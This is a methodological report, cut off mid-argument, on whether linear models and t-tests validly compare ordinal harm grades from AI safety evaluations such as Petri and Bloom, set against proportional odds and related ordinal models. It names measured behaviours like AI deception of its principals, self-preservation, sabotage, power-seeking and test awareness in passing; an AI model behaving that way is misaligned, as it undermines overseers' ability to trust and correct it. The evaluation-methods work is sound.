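# Analysing ordinal safety grades with linear models: when the type I error rate holds

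## Ordinal grades in safety evaluations and what it means to treat them as metric

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when a request, a user or a situation gives it a chance to do harm. A program can check some outcomes, such as whether an exploit ran. Others require judgement, such as whether a reply reinforced a user's delusion or how far an agent went in deceiving the person it worked for. For these, developers write a rubric that lists the possible grades and describes some or all of them. A human rater or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another system's output) then uses the rubric to give each output a grade, usually a whole number. An evaluation produces hundreds or thousands of grades, and a summary rule turns them into the figure that readers see.

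Grades of this kind are ordinal, meaning that their categories have an order but no defined distances between them. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, a 4 is worse than a 3 and a 3 is worse than a 2, but the rubric does not define how much worse. Averaging the grades treats every step as equal. A linear model, here a t-test or a regression on the category numbers, does the same, and its coefficients are differences in mean grade. Statisticians call this treating the grades as metric. The method is quick, and most readers know what a difference in means is. Whether it also leads evaluators to report differences between systems that do not exist depends partly on the grades themselves.

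### Rubrics in current use

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every one of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK AI Security Institute now develop it, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the procedure. An audit starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. One language model, the auditor, invents a user and a setting to fit the seed and talks with the system under test, the target, for up to 30 turns. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and grades it from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in dimensions, which include sycophancy, awareness of the test and "concerning" conduct in general. On most dimensions, a higher grade is worse.

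Petri's original judge grades each dimension from 1 to 10. Its documentation, safety-research's *Scorer*, describes each default dimension in a single line. For example, "concerning" means that the target does something concretely concerning or dangerous. *Scorer* also shows users how to write their own dimensions, but both of its examples describe only the two ends of the scale. For power-seeking, 1 stands for none and 10 for "active power acquisition attempts". The documentation does not define a 4 or explain how it differs from a 5. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge must also write a justification for every grade above 1, so the lowest grade works as "nothing to report". The step from 1 to 2 is therefore a step from absence to presence, which is hard to equate with the step from 6 to 7.

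Petri's results are means. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers ran each target on 181 seeds with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts, and had three judge models from different companies grade every transcript once. The charts show the average of the resulting 1,086 scores per target on each dimension, with a 95% confidence interval. They use a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 10. Subtracting 1 from a grade and dividing by 9 makes that conversion and keeps all nine steps equal. Anthropic warns that the averages mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour at all, and that number is largely arbitrary. A seed about blackmail, for example, may offer no occasion for flattery. For that reason alone, many transcripts will probably get the bottom grade on any given dimension.

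Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures one behaviour at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models then invent scenarios, play them out with the target model and grade each conversation from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. Bloom also usually summarises the grades differently, with a headline figure called the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations graded 7 or more. For the release, the team tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour.

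A cut-off at 7 uses only the step from 6 to 7 and ignores the other eight. In the elicitation rate, a conversation graded 6 counts the same as one graded 1, and a 7 counts the same as a 10. The rule requires agreement only about which side of the cut-off a conversation falls on, not about the distances between grades. Accordingly, Gupta and colleagues checked their judge by labelling 40 transcripts by hand and sorting the grades into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). They cared most about agreement in the low and high groups, where their preferred judge did best. But they also use means and report differences in points, which treats the grades as metric. In one experiment, they varied the model that plays the user and compared the grades of an ordinary target with those of a target instructed to grow ever more peppy. The gap was about 6 points with most of the user models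 and 1 point with GPT-5.

The version of Bloom that runs on Petri's machinery has a fuller rubric. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a language model writes a rubric for each behaviour and describes four ranges of grades: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. The ranges differ in width, so moving from one description to the next can take two steps or three. If a user kept the original tool's cut-off of 7, it would fall inside the third range and separate conversations that share a description. Users who run each scenario several times can merge the repeated grades by taking the mean (the default), median, mode or maximum. The maximum depends only on the order of the grades, but it measures how bad the behaviour gets, while the mean measures how bad it usually is.

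Developers publish such grades in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, and ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and graded on roughly 30 dimensions. A companion note, *Petri*, reports that when Anthropic ran the public tool on Claude Mythos Preview, it averaged the scores over all investigations and all three judge models. With so many sessions, even small differences in a mean can look reliable, and a phrase like "slightly behind" rests on such differences.

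A later card summarises its grades in a way that fits the rubric. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale that Anthropic used when it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools. A judge graded from 1 to 10 how far a given internal state, such as the recognition of a test, showed up in the readouts. A 1 means that the state is absent. Grades from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state has no link to anything the model does. Grades of 6 or above mean that the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts graded 6 or above. For evaluation awareness, this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The share is easier to interpret than a mean would be, because the cut-off lies where the rubric's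 wording changes, whereas the rubric does not define any difference between a 2 and a 5.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, assigns ordinal grades to whole systems rather than to individual replies. Its evaluator models mark each reply only as violating a hazard standard or not. The share of violations then determines the system's grade on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent.

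Five-point harm scales for single replies date back to early work on breaking safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and reported both the mean grade and the share of replies graded 5. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), used a composite score. Its judge recorded whether the system refused and graded the reply from 1 to 5 for convincingness and for specificity. A refusal scored zero, and any other reply scored the average of the two grades, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In addition to the assumptions behind taking a mean, this composite also assumes that one step of specificity offsets exactly one step of convincingness.

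### Ordinal and metric scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. Grades of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could become 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and still be consistent with the rubric. On a metric scale, the differences between the numbers also have meaning. Temperature in degrees Celsius is metric because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30.

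Treating ordinal grades as metric fixes how much each difference between grades counts relative to the others. Suppose two systems each give 100 replies. The first gives 90 harmless replies (grade 1) and 10 severely harmful ones (grade 5). The second gives 60 harmless replies and 40 slightly harmful ones (grade 2). Both have a mean grade of 1.4, because moving one reply from 1 to 5 raises the mean as much as moving four replies from 1 to 2. An evaluator may accept or reject this weighting, but the rubric did not set it. The share of replies graded 4 or higher does separate the systems, at 10% for the first and 0% for the second, but using it to compare them means judging that the second system's 40 slightly harmful replies do not matter.

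Developers often advise users to interpret differences between scores rather than absolute scores. Meridian Labs, for instance, recommends comparing runs of Petri by how far their grades differ, because judges are reasonably consistent within one rubric even where their calibration across dimensions is imperfect. If a judge is too strict by the same amount in every run, taking the difference removes that error. But the ordinal problem remains, because a difference between two mean grades assumes equal steps between grades.

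Some auditors avoid the mean. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for signs that a provider's interests shape a model's replies, as journalists had reported of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on topics sensitive to China's government. Their judge graded replies on a scale with a verbal description for each point, from factual objectivity to explicit censorship, and they tried versions with 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. They argue that the mean is inappropriate because the distances between such labels are unequal, so they used medians. For each question, they subtracted the median grade of the other models from the grade of the model under audit, then took the median of these differences over all questions. To assess how far chance could explain the result, they used a bootstrap, drawing new sets of questions at random from the original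 set 20,000 times and recomputing the result for each.

Replacing the mean with the median at the end does not avoid the metric assumption, because the procedure still subtracts grades. Subtraction treats a move from 1 to 3 as twice the size of a move from 4 to 5, which is correct only if the steps between grades are equal.

Researchers also make this assumption when they combine different scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade the sentiment and toxicity of several hundred sentences on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted every grade to the range from 1 to 7 and compared the averages with those of human raters. The conversion turns a 0 on the scale from −3 to 3 into a 4, the midpoint, but the judges did not use the scales that way. On the scale from −3 to 3, they rated toxicity too high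 by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this is probably because a zero reads as "neutral" and not as halfway to the maximum. Across their designs, changing only the scale moved the average by up to 0.93 points.

### A latent scale with thresholds

One way to reason about ordinal grades is to suppose that every output has an exact degree of harm, a number on a continuous metric scale that nobody observes. Statisticians call this the latent scale. Thresholds divide it into sections, and a rater or judge reports only the section in which the output lies. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, apply this idea to LLM judges at the UK AI Security Institute. Their model of a 1–10 rubric has nine thresholds, and an output whose latent value lies between the third and the fourth receives a 4. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data, so they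 need not be evenly spaced, and their spacing indicates how wide each grade is.

The latent scale has no natural unit. Dubois and colleagues point out that an effect on it does not translate directly into points on the rubric, and they suggest simulating grades from the fitted model to see how large the effect is in practice. The latent scale is an assumption, and using it does not require believing that harm is really a single quantity. It is useful because it gives "more harmful" an exact meaning against which to check a method.

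The rest of this report uses a small example in which outputs receive one of five harm grades, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). The thresholds between grades are at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on the latent scale. System A's outputs follow a normal distribution on this scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. System B is somewhat more harmful, with a latent mean of 0.4 and the same standard deviation.

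| Grade | Section of the latent scale | Share for system A | Share for system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | above 2.0 | 2% | 5% |
| Mean grade | | 1.56 | 1.92 |

The shares show many harmless outputs and few severe ones, as expected of a reasonably safe system. They follow from the normal curve. About 30.9% of system A's outputs lie above 0.5, 15.9% above 1.0, 6.7% above 1.5 and 2.3% above 2.0. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the shares in the table, which add up to 99% for A because of rounding.

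The same four figures also give the mean grade. Every output starts with a 1 and gains one point for each threshold that it passes, so

mean grade = 1 + 0.309 + 0.159 + 0.067 + 0.023 ≈ 1.56.

The mean grade is 1 plus the sum of the shares of outputs above each cut-off. Bloom's elicitation rate uses only one of these shares, while the mean weights them all equally, so the two summaries are more similar than they first seem. When severe outputs are rare, most of the amount by which the mean exceeds 1 comes from the low cut-offs. For A, more than half of it comes from the lowest cut-off, between harmless and slightly harmful.

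The median is 1 for both systems because more than half of each system's outputs are harmless, so it does not show that B produces outputs graded 4 or 5 about twice as often as A (13.6% against 6.7%).

Equal differences on the latent scale can produce unequal differences in mean grade. A and B differ by 0.4 on the latent scale and by 0.37 in mean grade, but these numbers are close only because of where the thresholds lie. A third system with a latent mean of −0.4 would have a mean grade of 1.30. It would also differ from A by 0.4 on the latent scale, but by only 0.26 in mean grade, because most of its outputs lie far below the lowest threshold, where a change in harm leaves the grade unchanged.

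### False positives, power, bias and intervals

An evaluator who compares two systems sees only a sample of their outputs, and two samples will differ a little even when the systems do not. A statistical test therefore starts from a null hypothesis that there is no difference, which for a t-test means that the two mean grades are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The evaluator reports a difference when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, usually 5%.

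The type I error rate is how often a test gives a significant result when its null hypothesis is true. It should match the test's stated level. If an evaluator compared a system with an exact copy of itself a thousand times, with fresh samples each time, a sound test at the 5% level would give a significant result about 50 times. A test that did so 120 times would have a type I error rate of 12%. Statisticians usually check this property first when they ask whether a linear model works on ordinal grades, because the p-value calculation relies on assumptions that grades spread unevenly over five categories violate. The textbook t-test, for example, assumes normally distributed data.

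A type I error rate depends on which null hypothesis the evaluator is testing. The hypothesis could be that two systems have equal mean grades, equal shares in every category, or equal means on the latent scale. In the running example, these hypotheses are either all true or all false, because both systems have the same thresholds and the same latent standard deviation. If one system had a larger latent standard deviation, one hypothesis could be true while another was false. A test could then keep its nominal error rate for equal mean grades but exceed it for equal latent means.

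Power is how often a test detects an effect that exists. A t-test at the 5% level detects the difference between A and B in about 65% of evaluations with 100 outputs from each system, and in about 91% with 200 from each. A method can have a perfect type I error rate but little power, and an evaluation with little power is a poor basis for calling two systems equally safe.

A confidence interval gives a range of values instead of a yes-or-no result. If evaluators repeated an evaluation many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If 100 outputs from each system happened to show exactly the true difference of 0.37 grade points, the interval would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.68. This interval excludes zero, so the corresponding test is significant, but it includes both trivial differences and differences nearly twice the estimate.

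An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the quantity it should measure. Larger samples narrow confidence intervals and raise power but do not reduce bias. In very large samples, even a bias too small to matter becomes statistically significant. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that 67% of the judge designs in their rating experiments differed significantly from the human raters, although the average deviation was 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. They therefore report the size of the differences and give the p-values little weight.

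### The grades as given and the harm behind them

Whether to trust a linear analysis of safety grades depends on two separate questions: whether the test keeps its type I error rate for the grades as given, and whether the grades track what they are meant to measure. Mathematics and simulation can answer the first, which concerns only the calculation. For example, they can show whether a t-test keeps its error rate when the grades are mostly 1s with a few 5s, when the spreads are unequal, or when the data are like Petri's, where 1,086 scores come from 181 seeds. The answer to the second question depends on the rubric and on the rater or judge, and no property of the test can settle it.

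A significant difference in grades can be real even when the systems are equally harmful. Suppose systems A and B in the running example both have a latent mean of 0, but the judge mistakes B's blunt style for harm and places each of its outputs 0.4 too high on the latent scale. B's grades then have the distribution in the right-hand column of the table. A t-test on 100 outputs from each system will find a significant difference in about 65% of evaluations. This is the test's power to detect the real difference in mean grades, 1.56 for A and 1.92 for B. But if the evaluator interprets the result as a difference in harm, all of these findings are false positives, and doubling the sample raises their rate to 91%.

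## Five regression models for graded outputs

A regression model relates an outcome, here a grade, to one or more covariates. A covariate is something the evaluator knows about each output, such as which system produced it. Comparing two systems requires only one covariate, x, which is 0 for outputs of system A and 1 for outputs of system B. The coefficient of x describes how system B's grades differ from system A's.

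Five models are commonly discussed for grades, and they differ in the kinds of change they allow. Inerle, Pauly and Berger (2026) present all five in *A Simulation Study to Compare Inferential Properties when Modelling Ordinal Outcomes*, and the formulas here follow theirs except for a reversed sign. Y is the grade and k is the number of grades. A cut r separates the grades up to r from those above it, so five grades have four cuts.

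### The linear model

The linear model treats the grade as an ordinary number:

Y = β₀ + β₁x + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

β₀ is the mean grade of system A, β₁ is B's mean grade minus A's, and ε is a single output's grade minus its system's mean. The model has three parameters (β₀, β₁ and σ²), however many grades the rubric has. When x is the only covariate, the test of β₁ is the standard t-test.

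The model assumes both systems share one σ², so it cannot represent a difference in spread. It also allows impossible grades, because a normal distribution gives some probability to a grade of 2.37 or 0.4. With further covariates, even the predicted mean can fall below 1 or rise above 5. The model also does not describe how many outputs get each grade.

### From the latent scale to the odds

The other four models start from the latent scale. Write Y* for an output's position on that scale, and suppose that

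Y* = βx + ε.

System A's outputs centre on 0 and system B's on β. With thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄, a grade is at most r exactly when Y* is at most θᵣ. If F(z) denotes the probability that ε is at most z, then

P(Y ≤ r) = P(βx + ε ≤ θᵣ) = F(θᵣ − βx).

Statisticians call this a cumulative model because it describes the share of outputs at or below each grade. The share graded exactly 3 is the share graded 3 or lower minus the share graded 2 or lower. The model has no intercept β₀ because shifting all the thresholds and the centre of the scale by the same amount would leave every share unchanged.

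The usual choice for F is the logistic distribution, F(z) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)). Its curve is a bell much like the normal one, with slightly heavier tails and a standard deviation of about 1.81. Its advantage lies in what it does to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. With the logistic distribution, the odds of a grade above r are

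P(Y > r) / P(Y ≤ r) = exp(βx − θᵣ).

The odds at cut r are exp(−θᵣ) for system A and exp(β) × exp(−θᵣ) for system B. Dividing the second by the first cancels the threshold and leaves exp(β), so moving from A to B multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cut, which is the proportional odds assumption.

A pure shift on the latent scale gives exactly proportional odds only if the latent distribution is logistic, because the cancellation depends on the logistic curve. In the previous section's running example, the latent scale is normal and system B lies 0.4 higher than system A. The ratio of B's odds to A's is 1.91 at the lowest cut, 2.00 and 2.19 at the middle cuts, and 2.49 at the highest, which is a modest departure from proportional odds.

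The meaning of a published coefficient's sign depends on how the model is written, so readers need to check the formula. Inerle and colleagues write θᵣ + βx where the formula above has θᵣ − βx, so in their notation a positive coefficient means lower grades. R packages also differ. Soenning's *A latent variable model* lists several that model the probability of falling below a cut and one that models the probability of falling above it. If each package gives βx the sign that matches its direction, the coefficients are the same but the thresholds have opposite signs.

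### The proportional odds model

Taking logarithms of the odds gives the proportional odds model in its most compact form:

log odds(Y > r) = βx − θᵣ.

If exp(β) is 2, system B has twice system A's odds of a grade above 1, twice its odds of a grade above 2, and so on up to the severe grade. With five grades, the model has five parameters: four thresholds and one coefficient.

The model does not assume equal steps, so it needs one threshold parameter for each cut between adjacent grades, or nine on a rubric from 1 to 10. Soenning points out that two parameters are enough if the analyst assumes evenly spaced thresholds, and considers this defensible when a scale has labels only at its two ends. Petri's example rubrics are labelled this way, but the step from 1 to 2 differs from the rest. Soenning describes a similar questionnaire, in which "never" stands apart from a run of evenly spaced answers,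 and would ideally estimate that one threshold without assuming even spacing.

The model rules out any comparison in which B is worse at one cut and better at another. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* explains that, with two groups, the coefficient completely defines how one group's distribution must shift to give the other's. In the earlier example, one system gave 90 harmless and 10 severely harmful replies, and its rival gave 60 harmless and 40 slightly harmful ones. The rival's odds of exceeding grade 1 are six times as high, but its odds of exceeding any higher grade are zero, so no single factor can describe both differences. A fitted proportional odds model would still estimate a single factor, and it would be above 1, making the rival look more harmful.

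Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, used the model to compare three LLMs whose answers graders marked as incorrect, partially correct or correct. An answer might be partially correct if it did the task well but included an invented link to the documentation. The model also had a term for each question's difficulty. The slides of the same title give odds ratios relative to GPT 4.1, which are each LLM's odds of a better mark divided by GPT 4.1's. The ratio was 1.73 for Claude 4 Sonnet (95% interval 0.92 to 3.26) and 1.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.54 to 1.91). Claude 4 Sonnet's estimated odds of a better mark were therefore 73% higher than GPT 4.1's at both cuts, but the interval includes 1, which corresponds to no difference.

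Many researchers write "the cumulative model" or "ordinal regression" when they mean proportional odds, although all four models built on the latent scale are cumulative. Inerle and colleagues reviewed papers from 2014 to 2023, mostly in psychology, that reported an ordinal model. Of the 396 within their scope, 205 used the proportional odds model. Another 136 specified the logistic version but not the model. In 105 of these, the researchers gave one odds ratio per covariate, which suggests they too had fitted proportional odds. Inerle and colleagues trace the proportional odds model to a 1980 paper by McCullagh.

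### Separate coefficients at each cut

The category-specific odds model, which goes back to Peterson and Harrell in 1990, gives the covariate its own coefficient at each cut:

log odds(Y > r) = βᵣx − θᵣ.

Now exp(β₁) is the odds ratio for getting any grade above harmless, and exp(β₄) is the odds ratio for getting the severe grade. With five grades, the model has four thresholds and four coefficients, eight parameters in all. Two systems also have eight shares that can vary freely, because each system's fifth share follows from the other four. When the comparison includes no other predictors, the model can therefore reproduce any observed shares exactly.

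Trouble comes with further covariates. Suppose that the covariate is the number of turns in a conversation, t, and that the fitted lines for the two lowest cuts are

log odds(Y > 1) = −0.8 + 0.1t and log odds(Y > 2) = −1.6 + 0.3t.

At t = 0 the lines are in the right order, with 31% of grades above 1 and 17% above 2. The second line rises faster, and the two cross at four turns. At six turns the model puts 45% of grades above 1 but 55% above 2. The predicted share with exactly grade 2 is the difference, −10%, which is impossible.

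Proportional odds models have equal slopes, so their lines are parallel and never cross. A category-specific model is valid only for covariate values at which all its lines stay in order. Inerle and colleagues describe this as a strong restriction on the covariates and one of the main sources of difficulty in their simulations. Peterson and Harrell's partial proportional odds model is a compromise that uses a single coefficient for some covariates and separate coefficients for others. Researchers have to choose which covariates get separate coefficients, and some leave the choice to an automatic procedure based on p-values.

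### Changes in spread

Two models add one parameter to the proportional odds model so that a covariate can affect the spread of the grades (a dispersion effect) as well as their level. Both models can use different covariates for level and spread, but a comparison of two systems uses x for both.

Tutz and Berger introduced the location-shift model in 2017:

log odds(Y > r) = βx − θᵣ − (r − k/2)γx.

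With five grades, r − k/2 takes the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For system B, the lowest threshold moves down by 1.5γ, the highest moves up by the same amount, and every gap between neighbouring thresholds widens by γ. A positive γ gives B more middle grades and fewer extreme ones, and a negative γ does the reverse. The coefficient β is now the average of the log odds ratios over the four cuts. The model has six parameters when there are five grades.

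Rearranging the formula shows how three of the models fit together. The location-shift model is a category-specific model whose four coefficients must satisfy βᵣ = β − (r − k/2)γ, which for five grades gives

β + 1.5γ, β + 0.5γ, β − 0.5γ, β − 1.5γ.

These lie on a straight line. If γ is zero, they are all equal and the model is the proportional odds model. So

proportional odds ⊂ location-shift ⊂ category-specific,

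where the symbol ⊂ means that the model on the left is a special case of the one on the right. Tutz and Berger worked out this nesting in detail in 2022. With three grades there are only two cuts, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so the location-shift and category-specific models are then the same. The location-shift model also inherits the problem of negative probabilities: if γ is negative enough to close a gap completely, two thresholds change places.

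The location-scale model, which McCullagh also proposed in 1980, changes the latent scale itself. It assumes Y* = βx + exp(γx)ε, so that B's latent standard deviation is exp(γ) times A's. With the logistic distribution this gives

log odds(Y > r) = (βx − θᵣ) / exp(γx).

It also needs six parameters for five grades. Under the formulas above, a positive γ means more spread here but less spread in the location-shift model. Dividing all the thresholds by the same positive number keeps them in order, so the model never gives a negative probability. But when γ is not zero, exp(β) is not an odds ratio, because the odds ratio at each cut depends on the threshold's value.

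Setting γ to zero again gives the proportional odds model. In general, though, the location-scale model does not belong to the chain of nested models, because its parameters enter as a quotient rather than a sum. The two dispersion models can still agree closely, and they describe exactly the same sets of shares if the thresholds are evenly spaced and x only distinguishes two systems.

| Model | Parameters for five grades | What changes with B instead of A | What it rules out for two systems |
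|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | Mean grade | A difference in spread |
| Proportional odds | 5 | Odds at all cuts, by one factor | Odds ratios that differ between cuts |
| Location-shift | 6 | Average log odds ratio, and the gaps between thresholds | Log odds ratios that do not lie on a straight line across the cuts |
| Location-scale | 6 | Latent mean and latent standard deviation | Odds ratios that one shift and one stretch of the latent scale cannot produce |
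| Category-specific | 8 | Odds at each cut, by separate factors | Nothing, until other covariates enter |

### Two systems worked through

Suppose an evaluator grades 200 outputs from each system and the counts match the shares in the running example, rounded to whole outputs.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 138 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 5 | 1.565 |
| System B | 108 | 37 | 28 | 16 | 11 | 1.925 |

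The linear model's estimate of β₁ is 1.925 − 1.565 = 0.36 grade points. The standard deviation of the grades is 1.00 for A and 1.22 for B, and the standard error of the difference is 0.112. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.58, and the p-value is about 0.001. Taken literally, the fitted model also predicts that about 31% of A's grades fall below 1, the lowest possible grade.

Software fits the proportional odds model by maximum likelihood, finding the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. For these counts, β is 0.66 with a standard error of 0.20, and the thresholds are 0.81, 1.64, 2.54 and 3.55. The odds ratio is exp(0.66), or about 1.93, with a 95% interval from 1.30 to 2.87. The p-value is again about 0.001. Both models indicate that B's grades are worse, but their estimates of the difference are in units that do not convert directly into each other.

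The thresholds look different from those in the running example (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0) because the logistic distribution is wider than the normal one. Dividing the estimates by the logistic standard deviation of 1.81 gives thresholds of 0.45, 0.90, 1.40 and 1.96 and a shift of 0.36, close to the true 0.4. Unlike the linear model, this model also predicts how many outputs receive each grade. It predicts 5.6 severe outputs from A and 10.5 from B; the actual counts were 5 and 11.

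An evaluator can check proportionality without a model by splitting the grades at each cut, counting each system's outputs above and below it, and computing the odds ratio. At the lowest cut, system B has 92 outputs above and 108 below, and system A has 62 above and 138 below, so the odds ratio is (92/108) / (62/138) = 1.90.

| Cut | A: above, below | B: above, below | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
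|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 62, 138 | 92, 108 | 1.90 | 1.26 to 2.85 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 32, 168 | 55, 145 | 1.99 | 1.22 to 3.25 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 14, 186 | 27, 173 | 2.07 | 1.05 to 4.08 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 5, 195 | 11, 189 | 2.27 | 0.77 to 6.66 |

The odds ratios rise slightly, and the fitted value of 1.93 lies near those of the lower cuts, where most of the information is. A location-shift model with β = 0.73 and γ = −0.06 would imply ratios of 1.90, 2.01, 2.14 and 2.27, which match the data almost exactly. But with intervals this wide, the rise is far too small to justify an extra parameter. A real difference in spread can produce a much steeper rise. If B had the same latent centre as A but 1.5 times its standard deviation, the ratios at the fitted thresholds would be 1.31, 1.73, 2.33 and 3.27.

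The check is weakest at the top cut, where it matters most for safety, because only 16 of the 400 outputs are severe. The odds ratio there could be anything from a slight advantage for B to a more than sixfold disadvantage. A formal test, which compares the fit of the proportional odds model with that of the category-specific model, has the same limitation. With very many outputs, the test rejects proportionality over departures too small to matter, such as the one that the normal latent scale creates here. The size and direction of the odds ratios are therefore more informative than a yes-or-no test of the assumption.

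### Progress through laboratory tasks

The same regression models apply to any ordered outcome, including how far a person gets through a task with a system's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether LLMs help people with little laboratory experience carry out work that could be misused. They assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, using low-risk materials. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had LLM access.

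The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 participants with LLMs, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

A yes-or-no outcome also discards partial progress. For four of the tasks, the team defined a sequence of steps, recorded the furthest step each participant reached, and fitted a separate proportional odds model to each task. The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of getting beyond any given step. The team used Bayesian estimation, which gives a probability distribution for the odds ratio instead of a p-value. The probability that the ratio was above 1, in favour of the LLM group, ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. This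 suggests a benefit, but the evidence is not strong for every task, since the lowest figure leaves about a one in five chance that LLM access did not help. The four results are also not independent, because they come from the same participants.

The published success rates are enough to compute odds ratios for three of the tasks at two late cuts, an intermediate milestone and full success.

| Task | Odds ratio at the milestone | Odds ratio at full success |
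|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| Molecular cloning | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| RNA quantification | 2.19 | 1.65 |

The remaining task, virus production, has an odds ratio of 1.65 at full success. Its milestone and its success criterion used different measurements, so they are not two cutpoints on the same scale.

The cell culture results come close to proportional odds. In molecular cloning, the LLM group was ahead at every step except the last, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. This reversal could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for the final odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.91, but a single odds ratio for the whole task hides it.

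How much this matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. A proportional odds model estimates a single effect across all steps, so plentiful data on early steps, such as starting a task at all, help to estimate the effect on the rare final step. If the proportional odds assumption holds, this is a legitimate gain in power. If LLMs mainly help novices to get started, the model overstates how much LLMs help them finish, which is the most important thing to know when assessing biological risk. Hong and colleagues argue that getting further still matters, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. A sequential model, from a different family of ordinal models, could address that argument more directly. It analyses each step only among people who passed the previous one, and with a separate coefficient for each step it can show whether the help comes early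 or late.

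## Why a linear model's test can keep its error rate on ordinal grades

A linear model can make wrong predictions for individual outputs, including impossible grades below 1. Its test can still be valid because it uses only the difference between two average grades and an estimate of how much that difference varies from sample to sample. Whether the test keeps its type I error rate depends on how good that estimate is and on which null hypothesis the evaluator is testing.

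### Three null hypotheses

Two systems have identical grade distributions if they have the same share of outputs in each grade, as when an evaluator compares a system with an exact copy of itself. The distributions stay identical whatever numbers are assigned to the grades.

The hypothesis of equal mean grades is weaker than that of identical distributions, because different distributions can have the same mean. Both systems in the earlier pair had a mean grade of 1.4, but only one gave severely harmful replies. Whether the means are equal also depends on how the grades are numbered. If the severe grade counted as 10 instead of 5, the two means would be 1.9 and 1.4.

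The hypothesis of equal centres on the latent scale is that β = 0 in the models built on Y*. It agrees with the other two hypotheses if the systems share their thresholds and latent spread, but may differ from them if one system's outputs are more spread out.

Kromrey and Hogarty (1998), in *Analysis Options for Testing Group Differences on Ordered Categorical Variables*, point out that the usual tests for comparing groups have different null hypotheses. The t-test's null hypothesis is equal means, the chi-square test's is equal shares in every category, and the cumulative logit test's is equal cumulative odds. Researchers often treat these three hypotheses as one question, "do the systems differ?", and choose a test by habit.

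### The large-sample argument

Write Ȳ for the average of a system's observed grades, s² for their sample variance and n for their number. One version of the test statistic is

T = (Ȳ_B − Ȳ_A) / √(s²_A/n_A + s²_B/n_B),

and the evaluator reports a difference when T lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96. The argument that this happens about 5% of the time under equal means takes four steps.

A grade on a rubric from 1 to 5 is a bounded number, so it has a mean μ and a finite variance σ². The variance is at most 4, which occurs when half the outputs get a 1 and half get a 5.

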